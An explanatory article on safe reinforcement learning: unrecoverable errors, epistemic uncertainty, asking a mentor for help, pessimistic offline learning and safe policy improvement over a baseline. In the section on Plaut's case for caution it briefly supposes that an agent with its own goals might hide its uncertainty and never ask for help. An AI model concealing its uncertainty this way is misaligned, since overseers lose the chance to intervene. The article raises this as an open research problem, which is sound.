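# Pessimism, asking for help and safe fallback in reinforcement learning agents

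## Why unfamiliar situations are a problem for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions that have earned the most reward. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games and train language models. It works well when the agent meets situations like those it learned from. In unfamiliar situations, the agent's experience may give it no way to tell a good action from a bad one, and some bad actions do damage that no later good behaviour can make up for.

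An agent in an unfamiliar situation can assume the worst about what it does not know, ask someone who knows better, or fall back on behaviour its designers believe is safe. Researchers have proved theorems about all three responses and tested them in simulators, and driverless taxis and programs that write software now use versions of them. The hardest case for each response is one where no action is obviously safe.

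### A robot, its battery and its rewards

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, introduces the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which here is just its battery charge, high or low. It then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go back to base and recharge. The *reward* is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. A search that starts with a high battery may leave it low but never flat. If the battery is already low, a search sometimes runs it flat, and the rescuers then recharge it to high.

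The robot and its office form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state and reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A *policy* is a rule that says which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

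G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received 15 steps from now counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy.

Suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and that half of all searches on a low battery drain it and end in a rescue. Searching on a low battery then earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average. Recharging earns 0 and always leaves the battery high, which is the better state, so recharging is the better choice. The robot can learn this without being told, by searching on a low battery a few dozen times and finding that the average return is poor.

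*Regret* measures how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Murphy defines it as the gap in expected reward between the agent's policy and a reference policy, which may be the best possible policy or the behaviour of a human expert. Total regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, in which case the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret is called a no-regret algorithm.

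### Learning from mistakes one can recover from

The can-collecting robot loses three points each time it is rescued, then goes back to work with a full battery. In the same textbook chapter, a cart learns to balance a pole, which is returned to vertical after every failure. Trial and error depends on being able to recover from failure in this way. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try all possible behaviours, which works only if good behaviour later can offset any earlier mistake. Some proofs ensure this by resetting the agent at intervals. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. An MDP with this property is called "communicating", though many authors use "ergodic" for the same property or a stricter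 one.

Most physical machines would break before an agent had done a reasonable amount of exploring, according to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). An error is irreparable if no later good behaviour can make up for it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car crashing. Irreparable errors differ slightly from irreversible ones, because people can adequately repair some damage that they cannot undo.

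Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with a very strong guarantee. In any environment that a computer could in principle simulate, the agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible from whatever situation it is then in. To meet that guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything for ever, in case something better turns up. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or eventually become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward for ever, because an agent could stop exploring if one did.

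The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply to an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. But it exposes an oddity in the usual standard of success, which counts an agent as optimal once it has fallen into a trap because no agent could do better from there.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A much smaller example shows why an agent needs some outside information. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes an agent that starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One action leads to "heaven", where the agent receives reward 1 at every step, and the other leads to "hell", where it receives 0 at every step. The agent can never leave either state once it enters.

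If each action is equally likely to be the good one, any rule picks correctly with probability 1/2, so the agent's expected total reward over T steps is T/2. An agent that knew which action was good would collect T. The expected regret is therefore T/2, and the average loss per step stays at 1/2 however large T is. Favouring one action does not help. If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, its expected regret is pT when action 2 leads to heaven and (1 − p)T when action 1 does, so in one of the two cases it is at least T/2. The agent learns from the first reward which action was right, but too late to use the information. Osband and Van Roy note that this is true even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action leads where.

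Without further assumptions, a learner can do no better than guess. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge (such as a list of the catastrophic actions or one policy known to be safe), and that the agent gets outside help. They include in the first group a change of definition, which compares the agent with the reference policy only in the states the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent trapped in a permanently bad state has no regret, because the reference policy could do no better from there. This is hard to accept as a standard for surgery or driving.

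Heaven or Hell is a worst case. Real choices seldom give an agent so little information, since a new cliff edge, for example, resembles other cliff edges. The problem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible environment, but it leaves open how much an agent can achieve where familiar situations carry information about unfamiliar ones.

### When the data leave the right action open

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to run together here. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, separate them with a pair of questions. Will a tossed coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the second question and nothing settles the first in advance. Uncertainty due to chance is *aleatoric*, and uncertainty due to lack of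 knowledge is *epistemic*. If an agent must act at once, the difference may not matter. It matters a great deal if the agent can refuse, delay, or go and find out. (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have loaded too many meanings onto this pair of terms, but the plain contrast is enough for present purposes.)

Epistemic uncertainty becomes severe under *distribution shift*, when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those it trained on. A state unlike the agent's earlier experience is *out-of-distribution*. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of neural networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays. Networks trained on images from one hospital did worse on images from other hospitals than on new images from the original hospital.

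Better learning might fix a failure of that sort, but Plaut's main example is harder to fix. A robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients throughout training. When it is deployed, there is also a vase on the worktop. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and all three are compatible with everything the robot has experienced. Three reward functions could agree on every training state and differ only where a vase is present. The robot would have received the same data under each of them, so no method of learning from those data alone can identify the right one.

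Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved a result with the same structure. A hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, determines the correct label in region B and has no effect in region A, where labels are fair coin flips. All the training examples come from region A. No matter how many of them a learner sees, its uncertainty about region B stays at exactly one bit, but a single example from region B removes it. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and Young's construction shows that anyone using this definition has to specify which data. Similarly, the robot could make a million more cups of coffee on a clear worktop without learning anything about vases, while one sentence from its owner would resolve its uncertainty.

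The vase example fits narrowly trained agents best, because a robot built on a language model has been trained on plenty of text about vases. But even that robot faces a more specific version of the ambiguity, since it cannot tell from general knowledge whether this owner was about to throw this vase away.

### Plaut's case for caution

Plaut reasons that a deployed system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or nobody would have released it, so if it behaves badly in use, a likely reason is that something has changed. Plaut then considers three remedies other than caution and finds each useful but insufficient.

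One remedy is to train the agent on such a wide range of situations that nothing it meets in use is new. Adding vases to the training set would fix the coffee robot, but designers cannot list everything a general-purpose agent might meet, and new kinds of situations will keep arising after training. This approach can also require a lot of data. According to Young's work, if a fraction η of the training examples comes from the unfamiliar region, a learner needs on the order of 1/η examples before its uncertainty there falls appreciably. If one worktop in ten thousand has a vase on it, the robot needs to see roughly ten thousand worktops to become appreciably less uncertain about vases alone.

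Another approach is to accept that new situations will come and build agents that always generalise correctly. Agents often generalise well, but the vase example shows that they cannot always do so, because the training data do not determine which generalisation is correct.

The remaining remedy is constant supervision. There are too few people to watch every agent, and they are often too slow to check each action before the agent takes it. A second AI system could supervise instead, but it may misjudge the same unfamiliar situation. This last objection is weaker than the others, because a supervisor trained on different data may not fail in the same situations as the agent. It still cannot be relied on in situations that are new to both.

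Plaut concludes that agents should learn to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until help arrives. One person could then oversee many agents, because each would ask for help only when it needed it. When a risk is unavoidable, Plaut would have the agent pass the decision to a supervisor, who may well choose to take the risk.

The agenda also lists problems this approach does not address. Some failures were already present in training, but testers either missed them because they were rare or judged them acceptable. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely alone, and privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift. Plaut also concedes that asking for help may become impractical when agents greatly outnumber supervisors, but argues that in high-stakes fields nobody should deploy agents that people cannot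 at least partly supervise. Because commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them anyway, Plaut studies how agents can be cautious when they cannot ask for help.

A more serious objection is that an agent with its own goals might hide its uncertainty and never ask for help. Plaut grants that it probably would. The proposal is meant to shape agents during training so that they stay unsure of their true objective and have a reason to ask about it. Whether training can reliably produce such agents is an open question.

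### Pessimism, asking and fallback

*Pessimism* means judging an option by a low but plausible estimate of its value, so that lack of knowledge counts against it. Suppose the can-collecting robot has searched one corridor a thousand times, for an average of 1.5 cans, and another corridor twice, for an average of 3. A pessimistic agent subtracts a small penalty from the first average and a large one from the second, so it may well stay with the first corridor. Statisticians call the reduced estimate a lower confidence bound. Many exploration methods do the reverse, following "optimism in the face of uncertainty". As Osband and Van Roy describe it, the agent acts as though the most favourable plausible MDP were the true one, which draws it towards what it knows least about. This approach suits a world with resets. Pessimism is better suited to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the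 agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot run a trial to correct an overestimate. How well it works depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the records include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Pessimism cannot help the agent choose in Heaven or Hell, because the worst plausible value of both actions is 0.

An agent can get the missing information by asking a *mentor*, a person or system that shows the action it would take or takes over control. In Heaven or Hell, one question to a mentor who knows the right action reduces the expected regret from T/2 to zero. Asking at every step would amount to constant supervision, so the agent has to choose when to ask. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can keep both its regret against the mentor and its number of questions sublinear in T. However, the agent has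 to recognise when it does not know, and common measures of uncertainty can be misleading. One such measure is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Young proved that under some forms of training this disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change.

A *fallback policy* is behaviour the agent switches to when it does not trust its main policy. An agent that makes this switch *abstains*. The simplest fallback is a *safe default action*, which is assumed to do little harm whatever the true situation is, and is often to do nothing. Fallback requires no mentor, but an agent that abstains gives up reward and does not find out what its main policy would have earned. Fallback also assumes that a safe default exists. A coffee robot can stand still and do little harm, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may harm the patient.

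### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem about one of these responses holds in every environment that meets its assumptions, including environments nobody has built. Only a proof can show that a goal such as low regret in Heaven or Hell is impossible. The weakness of these theorems is their assumptions. Plaut admits that the algorithm behind the no-regret result for asking must compute perfectly how similar any two states are, which is unrealistic, and describes theoretical results as "conceptual signposts" for people who design practical systems.

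Controlled experiments test a working agent instead of relying on assumptions. Researchers can run the same agent with and without a rule for asking for help, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in results to the rule. The finding is established only for that test environment until someone repeats it elsewhere. For example, Plaut reports a video-game experiment in which the best rule was to ask for help at random moments. Plaut says this worked only because pursuing the wrong goal in that game did no harm.

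Field observations come from settings where errors have real consequences and where situations arise that no experimenter thought to include. Plaut cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The board found that the car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a normal crosswalk was partly to blame. Such an investigation can show that a kind of failure occurs and how it happened. A single crash doesn't provide the comparison needed to estimate how many collisions a more cautious car would have avoided, or how many needless stops it would have made.

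## Theorems on pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

Suppose a company has records of two options, A and B, each of which gives a reward between 0 and 1 whenever someone chooses it. The records contain 10,000 choices of A, with an average reward of 0.70, and 4 choices of B, with an average of 0.95. An agent must choose one option permanently, using only these records. This is about the simplest problem in offline reinforcement learning. Researchers call it a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine, and call each option an "arm".

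A *greedy* learner takes the arm with the highest average, so it picks B. A pessimistic learner first works out how far each average could plausibly be from the truth. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average differs from the true mean by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this margin is 0.014 for A and 0.68 for B. The lower confidence bounds are about 0.69 for A and 0.27 for B, so the pessimist picks A.

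The pessimistic choice may be wrong: if B's true mean is 0.95, choosing A yields about 0.25 less on average each time, and the agent never finds out. The argument for choosing A anyway starts with a bias in the greedy rule.

### Why the highest average misleads

Each average is unbiased on its own. But the greedy learner picks the highest one, and an average can be highest because the arm is good or because its few trials were lucky. Luck affects an average most when the sample is small. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the errors and the choice. If 100 arms are all worth exactly 0 and each is measured once with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest reading will be about 2.5 on average, and all of it is error.

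The greedy learner can choose badly even with plenty of data about the best arm. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best arm always pays 1/2, and every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If the dataset includes a single trial of each of ten inferior arms, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. The greedy learner then prefers that arm to the best one, no matter how often the best arm appears in the data. The paper also proves that for every dataset size of at least 500, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the data on average and the greedy rule still has an expected regret of almost 0.3.

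The lower-bound rule avoids this, as Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If every arm's true mean lies within its margin, the chosen arm is worth at least its own lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound, because the rule picks the arm with the highest one. So the regret is at most the gap between the best arm's true mean and its lower bound, which is at most twice the best arm's margin. The other arms' margins don't affect this limit. If A is the best arm in the opening example, the regret is at most 0.027. Adding a thousand arms with 4 trials each would raise that limit only slightly, because the margins would have to widen a little to keep all the intervals valid at once.

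### Pessimistic value iteration

Most agents make a sequence of decisions, and an early mistake can lead to states that barely appear in the records. Jin and colleagues extended the lower-bound rule to this setting with an algorithm called *pessimistic value iteration*. They consider tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

Ordinary value iteration works backwards from the last step. Once the agent has a value for every state at step h + 1, it can value an action at step h by adding the expected reward to the expected value of the next state. This calculation is a *Bellman backup*. An agent that knows the MDP can do it exactly, but an offline agent has to estimate it from the records. At each step, from H back to 1, the pessimistic version does the following:

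1. Estimate the backup for each state s and action a from the records.
2. Subtract a penalty, Γₕ(s, a).
3. Clip the result so that it lies between 0 and the most reward the remaining steps could yield.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and pass that result back as the state's value.

The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup for all states, actions and steps at once. Optimistic exploration methods add a bonus of the same form, so the pessimistic algorithm only changes its sign.

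An action's value includes the value of what follows it, so a penalty on a later action also lowers the value of the actions that lead to it. Suppose the can-collecting robot reaches a junction, turns left or right, and then makes one search. It has 100 records of each turn, 400 records of searching the left corridor with an average reward of 0.60, and 4 records of searching the right corridor with an average of 0.90. Hoeffding margins give penalties of 0.14 for each turn, 0.07 for the left search and 0.68 for the right search. After penalties, the left route is worth 0.60 − 0.07 − 0.14 = 0.39 and the right route 0.90 − 0.68 − 0.14 = 0.08. The robot turns left because it has so few records of the right search, even though it has as many records of the right turn as of the left.

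To see how much this costs, Jin and colleagues split the regret of any such algorithm into three parts:

regret = overestimation on the learned policy's path + underestimation on the best policy's path + choice error

Over- and underestimation here mean the difference between the agent's value for an action and the exact backup, added up over the steps. Choice error is the loss from failing to take the action with the highest estimated value, and an agent that always takes that action keeps it at zero or below. Overestimation is the dangerous part, since the agent steers towards whatever it has overrated. Subtracting a valid penalty removes it, because no estimate then exceeds the exact backup. In exchange the agent underrates actions, by up to twice the penalty. But underestimation only counts along the path of the best policy, so the final bound is

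regret ≤ 2 × E[ Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H) ]

where the average is over the states and actions that the *best* policy would visit. If the left route is the best one, the robot's regret is at most 2 × (0.14 + 0.07) = 0.42, however poor the records of the right corridor are. If the right route is best, the bound is 1.64, which is more than the whole reward on offer and so guarantees nothing.

The agent gets this guarantee without knowing which policy is best. It can also outperform the people or programs that produced the records, since many well-documented bad decisions don't weaken the bound.

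Jin and colleagues also proved that some of the remaining regret is unavoidable in *linear* MDPs. In these MDPs, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known numerical features of each state and action. For any algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected regret is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The upper bound for pessimistic value iteration exceeds this by a factor of roughly d × H, plus logarithmic terms, so the method is "optimal" only up to a factor that could be large in a long task with many features.

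### How much the records must cover

The standard measure of coverage compares how often a policy would visit each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is the policy's coverage coefficient, which Jiang and Xie write as C. A policy that spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data has a C of at least 10. If a policy would visit a pair that never appears in the data, its C is infinite. In the bounds Jiang and Xie review, regret against a policy grows in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of records, so ten times the C requires ten times the data for the same accuracy.

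Algorithms that act on their best estimates need *all-policy coverage*, a small C for every policy the agent might consider, because any badly covered policy could look good by luck. This is hard to achieve. For example, a task with 20 two-way choices in a row, where every sequence leads somewhere different, has over a million paths, so at least one path gets no more than a millionth of the data, however they are collected.

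Pessimistic algorithms need only *single-policy coverage*, meaning a small C for the one policy the agent is to match. If the data miss the best policy but cover a fairly good one, the guarantee still holds relative to the fairly good one. For example, hospital records might never include the ideal treatment but still allow an agent to do nearly as well as the best treatment that doctors often used.

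Pessimistic methods make good use of the coverage a dataset has, but they cannot add to it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees published between 2018 and 2025, treats coverage as the binding constraint on offline learning. When C is infinite, no method can reliably improve a policy without further assumptions. When coverage is poor, Steier advises estimating a range for a policy's value and collecting more data before deploying it.

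### When copying does better

If a competent person produced the records, the choices in them, as well as the rewards, are evidence about which action is best. Rashidinejad and colleagues asked whether the lower-bound rule makes full use of this evidence. In a bandit, C for the best arm is 1 divided by that arm's share of the data. They proved that the lower-bound rule has regret of order √(C/N) with N records, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no rule can improve on this rate when C is 2 or more.

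When C is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half the data, and a much cruder rule works better. This rule, copying, ignores the rewards and picks the arm that appears most often. Its regret shrinks exponentially as N grows. If the best arm supplies 80% of 100 records, the bound on the expected regret of copying is about 2 in ten billion. The corresponding figure for the lower-bound rule is around 0.1, before constants and logarithms. But copying can fail completely once the best arm drops below half the data, because a worse arm may then appear most often.

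A very large penalty makes the counts decisive and turns the lower-bound rule into copying, while a penalty near zero turns it into the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single penalty size achieves the best rate in both regimes, so getting both benefits by adjusting the penalty would require knowing beforehand how expert the data were.

This weakness is partly specific to the bandit. In a *contextual* bandit, the agent sees a situation, such as a patient's symptoms, before it makes its single choice. With at least two possible situations, the lower-bound rule matches the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, on data ranging from pure expert to scattered, and the type of data doesn't have to be specified in advance. For full MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a similar algorithm comes close to the best rate, and conjectured that pessimism could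 close a gap that remained for nearly expert data. Steier reports that Li and colleagues have since settled the worst-case data requirement for methods that estimate a model of a small MDP. Another way to use the choices recorded in the data is to copy the baseline policy only where data are scarce, which leads to guarantees of never doing worse than that policy.

### Greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules compared

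A more basic challenge came from Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They studied bandit rules that score each arm by

average reward + α/√n

where n is the arm's number of records. A negative α gives a pessimist, zero a greedy learner, and a positive α an optimist, which favours badly sampled arms even though it will never get to explore them. Xiao and colleagues compared these rules by the *minimax* criterion, which judges a rule by its regret in the worst problem that could have produced the given record counts. All three came out the same. Any α within a suitable range is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

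This is because the least-sampled arm determines the worst case. In the opening example, B might be much better or much worse than A, and 4 records are too few to tell which. A pessimist does badly if B is better, and an optimist does badly if B is worse.

This is compatible with the optimality results of Jin and colleagues and Rashidinejad and colleagues because the theorems address different questions. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm has at least a certain share of the data, while Xiao and colleagues allow it to be the arm with the fewest records. Pessimism is therefore the better rule if somebody has already tried the good options reasonably often. That is plausible for records of skilled work but much less so for records of random or incompetent behaviour.

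Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule is close to the best in every individual problem. For any algorithm, there are problems where its regret is many times that of some other minimax-optimal algorithm, and the ratio grows without limit as the dataset grows. In their simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic algorithm did better when the data concentrated on the best arm or on the tenth best, while the optimistic one did better when the data covered the poor arms and almost left out the good ones.

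One argument for pessimism is that it beats optimism more often, at least if chance decides which arms are well sampled. When five of ten arms, chosen at random, are well sampled, the pessimist's regret bound is lower than the optimist's in at least 99.6% of cases. With only two arms, each rule has the lower bound half the time. These results compare upper bounds on regret, but actual regret followed the same pattern in the simulations.

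The other argument, from Xiao and colleagues, changes the criterion by dividing the regret in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, given knowledge of which arm it is. Regret therefore counts for more when the data about the best arm are better. The pessimistic rule is optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor, and the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. This explains what pessimism is good at, but it is a weaker argument for being pessimistic, since someone who cared equally about all problems would have no reason to adopt the weighting.

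If the criterion is average performance instead, the greedy rule does at least as well as any other policy, including the pessimistic one. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) includes a proof of this for an agent that starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, called a prior, and updates it on the data. The average is taken over what remains uncertain after the update, and the greedy rule picks the action with the highest expected reward. "Greedy" has a slightly different meaning here, because the prior already pulls estimates from small samples towards ordinary values. If the prior counts as 2 extra records with an average of 0.5, B's estimate falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and the agent still picks B. If the prior counts as 20 such records, B's estimate falls to about 0.58, and the agent picks A. So a person who prefers pessimism has to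 distrust the prior, or care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average.

A pessimistic agent can maximise its worst-case reward or minimise its worst-case regret, and Jiang and Xie point out that these objectives can lead to different policies. In the opening example, the plausible range is 0.69 to 0.71 for A and 0.27 to 1 for B. Choosing A guarantees the highest worst-case reward, but the agent's regret could be as high as 0.31 if B turns out to be worth 1. Picking B with probability 0.41 and A otherwise reduces the worst-case expected regret to about 0.18, but also lowers the guaranteed reward.

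### Large state spaces

Counting records works only when states repeat. A robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice, so it has to generalise from similar states, and the theory needs assumptions about how it does so.

The linear MDP is the simplest case. Here the penalty in pessimistic value iteration is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the list of features for that state and action, Λ is a matrix that summarises the features in the records, and β sets the overall size. The penalty is small if the records contain plenty of variation in the direction of φ. If every state and action has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of matching records. With shared features, a policy can visit states that appear nowhere in the data and still have good coverage, as long as the records contain the same features in other combinations.

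For more general function classes, Jiang and Xie describe *version-space* pessimism. The agent starts with a set of candidate value functions and discards those that conflict with the data. It then scores each policy by the lowest value any surviving candidate gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, and the size of the state space does not appear in the bound. Taken literally, the method would have to search every policy and every candidate. A more practical version improves the policy in small steps, each time using the most pessimistic surviving candidate, and runs efficiently when the candidates are linear.

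The set of candidates usually has to do more than contain the true value function. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result in which a standard algorithm diverges even with infinite data and a one-parameter set that contains the true function. In 2021, Foster and colleagues proved that if the set contains the true value function and the data has good coverage (a small C), these two conditions alone do not allow any algorithm to guarantee an accurate evaluation of a policy from a reasonable amount of data. Most guarantees therefore also assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that the backup of any candidate is also a candidate. Adding candidates can break this condition, because the backup of each new function must be in the set too. An engineer who suspects that a model is too simple therefore cannot count on a bigger one to restore the guarantee.

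These results mostly do not cover deep neural networks. Version-space methods require a difficult optimisation, in which one network minimises an error while another maximises it. Jiang and Xie note that practical implementations replace part of this optimisation with standard updates and lose the guarantee. Pessimistic value iteration needs a valid margin of error for every state and action, which nobody knows how to calculate for a general network. A common shortcut applies the linear formula to the network's last layer, which also invalidates the proof. Many engineers instead penalise the agent for departing from the action probabilities in the data, but small departures at each step can multiply into a large one over a long task. Benchmark experiments are needed to judge how well such methods work.

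Steier reaches a similar conclusion. Some guarantees carry over to extremely wide networks trained in small steps, but most practical systems violate those conditions, and guarantees for them are "largely absent". Steier also distinguishes two ways offline learning can fail. Pessimism makes the agent too cautious when the features are right but the data has poor coverage. If the coverage is good but the features are wrong, the agent confidently fits the wrong function. Pessimism doesn't protect against this second failure because the penalty measures only the shortage of data, so more data would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

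### Deployment in a different environment

All these theorems assume that the records come from the environment in which the agent will act. Jin and colleagues formalize this as a condition called compliance. Whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even maliciously, but given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state must follow the same probabilities that the agent will face.

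The condition can fail even if nothing changes after the data are collected. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look pale, these patients are sicker, and nobody records paleness. The drug will appear to cause bad outcomes, and thousands of records will make that false conclusion look certain. Jiang and Xie list this problem, called confounding, among those that need different tools.

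Change after the data are collected is just as damaging. If option A's true mean falls to 0.50 the day after the records end, the pessimist still calculates a lower bound of 0.69. Another 10,000 old records would only narrow the interval around the outdated mean. The neighbouring field of *robust* MDPs looks for the policy whose worst-case performance is best over a given set of possible environments, which could include changed ones. However, somebody has to supply that set, and the theorems on offline learning derive theirs from the data alone.

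When the coffee robot meets a vase for the first time, its behavior depends largely on how it represents the worktop. If its state description leaves out vases, the new worktop looks like thousands of familiar ones and the penalty is tiny. If the description includes them, the robot has no matching records, and a penalty based on counts can push the value of every action down to zero. Pessimism could have steered the robot away from such a state if the robot had predicted it. Once the robot is there, every action has the same lower bound, as in Heaven or Hell, so the robot has no reason to prefer standing still to sweeping the vase onto the floor.

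## Theorems on never doing worse than an existing policy

A hospital that treats patients by an established protocol may care less about finding the best policy than about not adopting a worse one. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) notes that company managers likewise usually refuse to deploy an untested policy without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one. Researchers call the existing policy the *baseline policy*, and the problem of reliably matching or beating it *safe policy improvement*.

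Let ρ(π) be the expected return of policy π in the true environment. An algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if

P( ρ(new policy) ≥ ρ(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger loss. The outcome is uncertain because the dataset is a random sample. With δ = 0.05, if the user ran the algorithm many times, each time on fresh data, at most about one in 20 of the resulting policies would be worse than the baseline by more than ζ. An algorithm that always returns the baseline meets this definition, so the difficulty is to find improvements as well.

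### Testing a policy before release

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, base their guarantee on a final test. The user chooses δ and a minimum performance, which can be the baseline's. The algorithm then returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the user keeps the baseline.

The test has to use records of one policy to estimate the return of another. Thomas and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which multiplies the return of each recorded run by how many times more likely the new policy was than the baseline to take the recorded actions. Suppose the baseline turns left or right at random and the new policy turns left with probability 0.9. A run of ten left turns then gets a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. The resulting average is unbiased, but such a run occurs only about once in 1,024 runs and carries 35%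 of the total weight on average. A dataset of a few hundred runs will probably miss it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) cites a result by Guo and colleagues that the data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Testing several policies increases the risk of accepting a bad one. If each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies can raise the risk to 2δ. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the data to pick one candidate and save the rest for a single test of it. The candidate passes if its lower confidence bound reaches the required level. One version of the bound makes no false statistical assumptions but is very conservative. In simulations that allowed a 5% error rate, it made no errors. Two other versions, which the paper calls "semi-safe", give tighter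 bounds by relying on approximations, so their error rate can exceed δ.

The guarantee also covers only one update. The original paper bounded the chance of accepting any bad policy over k rounds of improvement at 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 updates, so it no longer guarantees anything.

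Later methods keep the same test but change how policies are selected or where the test is applied. *SNPL* (2025) selects and evaluates policies together, adding random noise to the selection so that it depends less on the quirks of one dataset. It checks several outcomes at once and returns the baseline if no policy passes on all of them. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the test to language models that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. It uses more than one answer only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement is positive. Its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of a large evaluation dataset.

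### Minimising worst-case regret against the baseline

A test of this kind accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Petrik and colleagues object that this wastes information when the records are good in some states and poor in others, since the agent could use the new policy in the well-recorded states and the baseline elsewhere. They consider every environment M that is compatible with the data and look for the policy π that maximises

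min over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(baseline, M) ]

The baseline scores 0, so the best policy scores at least 0. The best policy is therefore no worse than the baseline if the true environment is among those considered.

This criterion compares both policies in the same environment. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, although the two may come from different environments. Suppose the data leave two possible environments, and the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The baseline would fail the common test against itself, because its worst case is below its best case. Now suppose policy X earns 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while policy Y earns 2 in both. X improves on the baseline by 1 only in the first environment, and Y by 1 only in the second. Neither guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between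 them guarantees an average gain of 1/2 in either environment. Petrik and colleagues used an example with these numbers to prove that the best policy may have to randomise.

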